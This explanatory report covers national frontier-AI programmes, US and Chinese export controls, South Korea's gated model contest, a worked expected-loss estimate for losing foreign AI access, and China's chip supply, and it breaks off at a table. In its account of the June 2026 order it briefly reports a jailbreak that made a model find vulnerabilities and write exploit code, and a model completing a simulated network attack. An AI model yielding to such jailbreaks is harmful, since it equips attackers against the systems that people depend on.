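# National frontier AI programmes under export controls: why states build their own models and how they evaluate them

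## What a national frontier-model programme is and what it depends on

In a national frontier-model programme, a government pays domestic organisations to build an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is usually a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as translating, writing software or answering questions from the public. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability available anywhere at the time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, which makes the frontier an awkward standard to write into a government contract.

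*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that most of the G20 had a budget line for "sovereign AI" by 2026. Governments are funding it because few countries supply frontier AI. The paper cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. Other countries rent access or download models. Officials usually call their goal sovereignty or self-reliance. A usable definition is the ability to keep developing and running AI if foreign suppliers or governments withdraw. This ability comes in degrees, since a country can be self-reliant in data but still depend on others for chips.

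### How developers make and release a frontier model

A developer first gathers data from web pages, books and computer code, and often from images and audio. It removes duplicates and junk and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out close to random.

In pretraining, the first and usually most compute-heavy stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The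 arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which have to exchange results constantly.

A newly pretrained model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and maths or programming problems whose results a computer can check. This later training determines most of how the model behaves towards users, including what it refuses to do.

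This process produces the model's weights, the final values of its parameters, which are stored as a file. ETRI, a state-funded South Korean research institute, was pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters in late 2025. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds in memory. Weights are therefore easy to copy, but running a large model takes at least a server full of expensive chips.

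Some developers keep the weights and sell hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can end the service. Others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run under some licence. An open-weight release rarely includes the training data or the full training recipe, so whoever downloads it can use and adjust the model but cannot reproduce it.

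Suppose a labour ministry in a country with no frontier developer uses an assistant to answer questions about unemployment benefit. The assistant runs on a model hosted by an American company, so each citizen's question goes to that company's servers, which send back the reply. The ministry owns the website and the instructions given to the model, but it uses the model itself under a contract.

### What others can withdraw, and how fast

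Hosted access is the quickest thing to lose. The provider can end it, change its price or go out of business, and the provider's government can order it to stop. The ministry would notice within hours, as customers of the American developer Anthropic did in June 2026, an episode covered in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Buying the same model through a large cloud platform would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so the platforms' customers lost access at the same time. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* lists milder risks for public administrations, including suspended updates and sharp price rises.

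If the ministry instead runs a model on machines rented from a foreign cloud firm, that firm or its government can close the account. The contract or the government's order would determine how long the ministry has before it loses access. For comparison, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 gave data centres already renting computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes data localisation, which only determines where data are kept, from control over the technology that stores and processes them. A foreign firm's data centre in the capital provides localisation but not control.

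A chip cutoff takes effect slowly, because a foreign government can block the next shipment much more easily than it can stop chips that are already running. The ministry's assistant would go on answering, and the damage would build up over months and years as demand grew and parts failed. A team that trains models would be affected sooner, because its next model probably needs more chips than its last. South Korea's government is spending about 1.46 trillion won (some $1.1 billion) on 13,000 GPUs, which three domestic cloud firms will operate, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The state will own most of them, but all are B200s and H200s, designed by the American company Nvidia. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), American designers in turn rely on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly, and foundries rely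 on foreign equipment, a situation it calls "asymmetric interdependence". South Korean firms are leading makers of that memory, which gives Seoul some leverage but not a substitute for the GPU.

Nobody can recall weights that a ministry has already downloaded, but the developer can withhold the next version. An assistant built on the old weights would then work as well as before, while newer models become more capable. Governments can also restrict which models their own firms and allies may use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep copies of lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, and not to count on a download site staying open.

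Publishers, broadcasters, archives and online platforms, at home and abroad, hold most training data. If they refuse permission or raise their prices, this affects the next model rather than the current one. No government controls skilled people. They leave, usually over months or years, when somebody offers better pay or more chips, and they take know-how that a country cannot quickly replace. These flows can also change, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index for an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States.

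The table follows the ministry's assistant through five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Provider ends hosted access | Foreign cloud firm closes the account | Sales of new chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model | Service stops | Ministry has no such account | Little effect at first |
| Foreign open-weight model on a foreign cloud | No effect | Service stops until the ministry finds other machines | Little effect at first |
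| Domestic model on a foreign cloud | No effect | Service stops until the ministry finds other machines | Little effect at first |
| Foreign open-weight model on chips at home | No effect | No effect | Service continues but cannot grow |
| Domestic model on chips at home | No effect | No effect | Service continues but cannot grow; a successor is harder to train |

A ministry that owns a model still loses service if its cloud account closes, and one that owns chips still relies on an outside provider if the only adequate model is behind that provider's interface. A downloaded foreign model keeps today's service running as well as a domestic one if both run on the same domestic chips. Paying for a domestic model mainly helps with future versions, because it gives the government a team that knows how the model was built and can repair, retrain or replace it. That team still needs hardware and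 software, and *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that a domestically hosted model may depend on foreign chips, toolchains or updates.

### How export controls reach chips, weights and remote use

An export control is a legal restriction on supplying goods, software, technology or services to foreign countries or persons. The American system matters most here because American firms design most AI chips and run many of the leading models. Its main statute for commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies through the Export Administration Regulations.

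The supplier, not the customer, needs the licence. It may need one because the item is on a control list and the destination is restricted, because of what the buyer will do with the item, or because of who the buyer is. The Bureau can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a given product, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement can still apply after an item has left the country, so a Singaporean firm reselling American chips may need permission from Washington. Sanctions are a separate power with a similar effect. As Lawfare explains, the Treasury Department can make it unlawful for an American firm to keep doing business with a named person or body, and the provider must then shut off access. The labour ministry does not apply for anything in any of these cases, and it may have no standing to object.

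Chips are the simple case for export controls because they are physical goods that cross a border. In October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States that file reports.

Model weights can be sent abroad as a file, and export controls can treat that transfer as an export of technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of closed weights from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The rule gave preferential treatment to eighteen close allies, including South Korea. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. Stan reports that the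 formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule.

The law is least settled on remote use, which includes renting chips. As late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described renting as generally outside the controls, because the customer receives computing power and the chip stays where it is. The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, changed that for some customers by regulating the chips' end use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

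The other activity is sending questions to a hosted model, as the labour ministry does. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export", and because of it a Korean engineer in a Californian laboratory can need a licence to see her own team's work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts three advisory opinions from the Bureau, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions suggested that a model's reply was not an export either. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took the opposite position.

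Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely defence, which rests on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a rival can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough of its replies, access begins to look like a transfer. But the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The text of the regulations therefore seems to favour the objection to the government's reading. That would be little help to the ministry, because a provider has to comply or risk penalties long before a court rules.

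### Benchmarks, evaluation gates and South Korea's project

A government that pays for a model can judge its quality with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The labour ministry could build one from 500 past enquiries that its staff know how to answer correctly, run each candidate model on them, and compare the shares answered correctly. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be luck. Published benchmarks mostly test general skills such as mathematics, programming or scientific knowledge, and composite indices combine several benchmarks into one number. A developer who knows the test can also tune a model to it, which raises the model's score more than its ability.

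An evaluation gate is a scheduled assessment that determines whether a team or programme receives further public support. It lets a government start with several teams and commit most of its money later, when it knows more. The drawback is that teams will work towards whatever the gate measures, on the gate's timetable.

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model Project uses such gates. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened applications in June 2025 and asked for models with at least 95% of the performance of leading global models from the previous six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. In August it chose five consortia, headed by LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage, which proposed to build from scratch (without reusing another model's trained weights) and to let other companies use the results commercially. An assessment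 every six months was to eliminate one team until two remained, based on benchmarks, contests before experts and the public, and the number of models that others had derived from each team's work. The Korea Times (2025), in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, put the combined support at 200 billion won, or about $136 million. Each team was to start with around 500 GPUs and get more than 1,000 if it stayed in the project. The government lent GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research, while SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were themselves the project's GPU suppliers. It also bought data for the teams to share and offered each up to 2 billion won a year towards hiring researchers from abroad.

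The first evaluation was delayed from December 2025 to January 2026. Some teams could not get the GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to run at full specification, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*, and the ministry called such problems normal in the early stages of working with large clusters. By September 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still in the contest, with a third evaluation due by the end of the year. By then the ministry was also reportedly considering a separate company to build a frontier model (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

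## Estimating the risk that foreign AI will be cut off

A government estimating its risk of losing a foreign AI service has only a short record to work from. Hosted models have been in mass use for about four years, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The United States has once ordered a supplier to stop serving foreigners and has several times asked suppliers to hold back a model. Washington and Beijing have each written export rules broad enough to reach friendly countries, though Washington dropped one before companies had to comply and Beijing's is still a draft. These cases can't give a precise probability, but they show how much warning customers get, who loses access and how long the loss lasts.

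### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the administration learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

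At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, whether inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a licence for any exception and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

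Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so the effect on a customer depended on which model it used. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, singles out companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. A labour ministry that had waited another month to move its benefits assistant off an older model would have had no interruption.

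Lutnick issued the order in a private "is informed" letter. He cited a regulation on items that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review points out that the order nonetheless covered foreign nationals of every country, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies.

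Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). His answer matters more for estimating the risk than the legal dispute does, because the Department acted three days after the models' release and did not have to consult the diplomats who might have spoken up for allied customers.

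An administration official told Axios that officials had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that less capable models on the market could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. In all of these accounts, the dispute was between an American company and its own government, so an ally could not have lowered its risk by staying on good terms with Washington.

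The US lifted the restrictions in stages, starting with American institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that Lutnick let more than 100 of them use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5, the general model, returned worldwide the next day after 18 days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government on 30 June over access for its international Mythos partners, so a foreign company using Mythos to defend its networks waited longer than an American one.

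To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also flags harmless programming work more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Lutnick's terms, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

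### Requests without an order

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked its main competitor, OpenAI, to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The US government had never asked a company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July (Holmberg,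 *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

The delay lasted 13 days from the start of the preview, and existing customers could keep using GPT-5.5, so it was much milder than the order to Anthropic. But OpenAI complied though no law required it to, two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. A government that counts only formal orders will therefore underestimate how often Washington shapes foreign access.

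These requests are also hard to forecast. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a London defence institute. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official has said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Yet the government will have to explicitly approve the companies' lists of partners for restricted cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. An allied ministry therefore cannot check whether the model it plans to use next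 year would meet the criteria.

The third case involves Britain, one of America's closest allies. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had often received American models before their release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute early access to new models. Washington wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another explanation, "Because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, a little over two weeks after the first reports, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s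 testing of AI models* (2026).

Britain risked losing early knowledge of what attackers would soon be able to do, although no British user lost a service in those weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the institute had found in April that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A country without such results has less time to repair its networks. The episode also weakens the argument that only distant or hostile countries need to worry, since Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country does.

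### Rules that reach whole countries

General rules move more slowly than orders to single companies, which come suddenly and may end quickly, but they can change what an entire country can buy for years. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the clearest example so far. Besides controlling closed weights, it limited chip sales by country. Eighteen favoured allies could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and all other countries fell into a middle group with national caps. That group included Switzerland, Israel, and two members of both NATO and the European Union, Poland and Portugal. Each country in it could import up to roughly 50,000 leading GPUs between 2025 and 2027, unless it or its companies obtained special authorisation.

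The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in places Washington trusted. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying the rule "stifled American innovation".

The rule belongs in the record, though not as a cut-off, since no Polish data centre went without chips because of it. For four months, a government in the middle group that was planning a large computing centre had to assume a ceiling on its purchases, and an ally could be placed in that group without having done anything to cause it. A new administration then reversed the policy. A plan that takes five years to carry out will span at least one American presidential election, so today's policy is a weak guide to policy in the plan's later years.

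Chinese decisions also matter, because many countries would fall back on Chinese models if they lost access to American ones. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future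 of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft and the American order of June restrict nearly opposite things. Lutnick's order stopped people from using a model on American servers, but American controls have so far left open weights alone. The Chinese draft would control the installation of models abroad but not their use on Chinese servers. If the labour ministry normally used an American hosted model and kept a downloaded Chinese one in reserve, neither measure would take away both. The ministry would be more exposed if its reserve were a closed Chinese model that the developer still had to install in a local data centre, because the developer might need a licence just when the ministry needed the model.

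### Reasons to expect suppliers to keep selling

There is a good case that these fears are exaggerated. The United States promotes its AI abroad. In a July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, President Trump told the Commerce Department to support packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. Cutting off those buyers would undo the policy and push them towards Chinese models. After the June restrictions, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, similarly argued that the president had chosen a pro-innovation strategy and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The suppliers have even more direct reasons to resist a cut-off. By Anthropic's account, the government had recalled a commercial model deployed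 to hundreds of millions of people.

The record partly supports this. Fable 5 was available again in under three weeks, GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks, and the request about British testers did not last much longer. The US government never cut a friendly country off from every American model. A long and complete cut-off of an ally is therefore much less likely than another episode like June's.

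But commercial incentives did not prevent the June order. The official who signs such an order does not bear the supplier's losses, and security agencies may give those losses little weight. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If that view spreads, the United States may keep promoting exports of ordinary models but become more selective about who can use the newest ones.

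Short interruptions also do more harm than their length suggests, because much of the damage comes in the first hours, before anyone has switched to an alternative. The order gave Anthropic's customers no end date. On the third day, a manager could not know whether the original service would return that week or never, and so whether switching suppliers would waste money or prevent months of downtime. An 18-day outage announced a month ahead would do much less damage.

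The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that withdrawal of access threatens critical infrastructure because frontier AI increasingly matters to both attackers and defenders of networks. If Washington restricts a hosted model, defenders who use it might lose access, while attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines will keep theirs.

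### From the record to an expected loss

A government can combine these considerations in one calculation:

Expected yearly loss = *p* × *D* × *L* × (1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the probability of a cut-off in a given year and *D* is its length in days. *L* is the daily loss if users had no alternative, and *s* is the share of that loss that substitutes would prevent. If an older model or a different supplier could do 90% of the work, *s* is 0.9 and a tenth of the daily loss remains.

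Estimating *p* requires first defining the event. The first event to consider is the withdrawal of a leading hosted model from foreign users for at least a week. This happened in one of the four years from 2023 to 2026, a raw frequency of 25%. With so few years, statisticians often apply Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with the event and one without. The estimate becomes (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 33%. About 30% seems a defensible starting point.

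The risk might rise or fall. All the relevant cases fall in 2026, after models had become much better at finding software flaws, so earlier years may be a poor guide. Just Security also notes that the Commerce Department has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. On the other hand, if the voluntary review process works, officials should raise more of their objections before a launch, which would mean more delayed releases and fewer interruptions to services already running.

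No friendly country has lost access to all American hosted models in the past four years, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true yearly probability were 1%, four clear years would occur 96% of the time (0.99<sup>4</sup>). If it were 10%, they would still occur 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The record therefore barely distinguishes between two risks, one of which is ten times the other. A government has to rely on judgement about its relations with Washington and the legal tools available there, and it should say so openly.

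The daily loss is easier to estimate from its parts. If two million workers in a country use foreign-hosted models, and each saves 20 minutes a day of time worth $30 an hour, losing the models would cost $10 per worker per day, or $20 million a day in total. This figure and all the inputs in the next table are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Yearly probability | Days | Daily loss without substitutes | Share that substitutes prevent | Expected yearly loss |
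|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest hosted model withdrawn | 30% | 18 | $20m | 90% | $10.8m |
| All American hosted models withdrawn | 2% | 90 | $20m | 50% | $18m |

In this example, a complete cut-off is fifteen times less likely than the withdrawal of the newest model, but it contributes more to the expected loss because it would cost $900 million rather than $36 million. It would last five times as long, and substitutes would cover much less of the work because the older American models would also be unavailable. A finance ministry that planned only for another withdrawal like the one in June would leave out most of its expected loss.

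The formula assumes that users switch to substitutes at once. If it instead takes them two days to switch when the newest model disappears, and they have nothing in the meantime, they lose the full $20 million on each of those days. On each of the other 16 days, when they use a slightly worse model, they lose $2 million. The total is $72 million, which multiplied by 30% gives an expected yearly loss of $21.6 million, double the figure in the table. Rehearsing the switch could prevent much of this increase.

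The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling the probability, the duration or the daily loss doubles the result. Which input matters most therefore depends on how uncertain each one is. For the complete cut-off, the next table varies each input over a wide but plausible range while holding the others at their original values.

| Input varied | Range tried | Expected yearly loss | Highest result ÷ lowest |
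|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.2% to 10% | $1.8m to $90m | 50 |
| Duration | 18 to 365 days | $3.6m to $73m | 20 |
| Share that substitutes prevent | 90% to 10% | $3.6m to $32.4m | 9 |
| Daily loss without substitutes | $10m to $40m | $9m to $36m | 4 |

The expected loss depends most on the probability of a severe cut-off, which is also the hardest input to estimate from the record. More research on the daily loss would improve the estimate only slightly. Any official who presents a single expected loss to the nearest million is therefore concealing a guess about American politics, and a range would be more honest.

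A block on new chips does not fit the formula as it stands, because the daily loss starts near zero and grows. If it rises by a constant amount *g* each day, the total after *T* days is roughly *gT*²/2, so doubling the length of the block quadruples the loss. With *g* at $50,000, again for illustration, the total would be $250 million after 100 days and $1 billion after 200. A government should therefore worry much more about long interruptions to its chip supply than about brief ones.

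The expected loss is an average, so it can also hide how severe the worst case would be. A cut-off may be most likely during an international crisis, when a country most needs the service, so the probability and the daily loss would rise together. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid such an event, much as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. It should also list the services that could not tolerate an 18-day interruption, such as benefit payments or power grid monitoring, and give them a tested fallback regardless of the formula's result.

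Substitutes are the input that a government can change most directly, but a substitute counts in full only if it is independent of the main service. Suppose a fallback would prevent 90% of the loss when it works, but half the disputes that cut off the main service also cut off the fallback. It would then prevent only 45% of the loss on average. A second American supplier gives good protection against an order aimed at one company but very little against one aimed at a country.

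Each further substitute also adds less benefit. In the complete cut-off above, raising the share of losses that substitutes prevent from 50% to 80% would save $10.8 million a year, and a country might manage that with a downloaded foreign model and enough machines to run it. Raising the share from 80% to 90% would save another $3.6 million a year. If a domestic model provides only this last increase, continuity of service will justify only a small part of its cost, and the value of later versions would have to justify the rest.

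## What happened in China under chip export controls

China has spent longer than any other country trying to stay near the AI frontier while another state restricts its access to chips. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have kept releasing models that trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Because the supply never stopped completely, this is good evidence about the effects of a shortage but only weak evidence about the effects of a full cut-off.

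### Four years of changing rules

In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese firm could no longer have them delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) summarises rules issued between December 2024 and early 2025, which tightened the limits on chips and on the machines a country needs to make its own when it can't buy them.

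Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for the H200 and similar chips would be refused with a review of each application. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United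 States to buyers inside China or Macau, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

Far fewer AI chips reached China than US licences allowed. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July.

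Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price, so either most of that stock was not yet in Nvidia's reported sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

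The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, and in November it also restricted renting them. It has not blocked exports of the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). At the end of 2026, China therefore appears to restrict the H200 more tightly than the United States does.

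### How Chinese developers found computing power

Chinese companies relied heavily on foreign chips, including chips they bought legally before Washington closed each gap in its controls. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes a training run of less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market and could sell it there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. A stockpile of such chips can delay a control's effect well past its start date.

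A cluster of 10,000 H200s could train Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, in roughly 12 days. Each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the cluster would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The same cluster would need over six months to train OpenAI's GPT-5 and about four years to train Grok 4, from the American company xAI, if Epoch AI's much less certain estimates for those two are right. Besides final training runs, developers need chips for experiments, failed runs and answering customers' questions.

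The contribution of domestic accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, is the hardest to measure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In the same week Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said its chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that joining many of them into clusters could compensate. Both statements are now old, and Kessler was defending controls that would have looked less effective if his estimate had been higher. The applications for 3.4 million American chips amount to seventeen times his maximum for Huawei. Sellers may well have asked for more than they expected to get, but if demand was anywhere near that scale, Huawei and its domestic competitors probably could not meet it.

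Other companies rented chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, five times Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales in the quarter to October. Renting therefore looks like a major source of computing power, but the total measures only the value of the deals, and nobody has published how much of the capacity was used to train leading Chinese models.

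### Doing more with less computing

Chinese developers also reduced the compute each model needs. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for each token, so it does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model the same size. The next table lists estimated training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

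| Model | Country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
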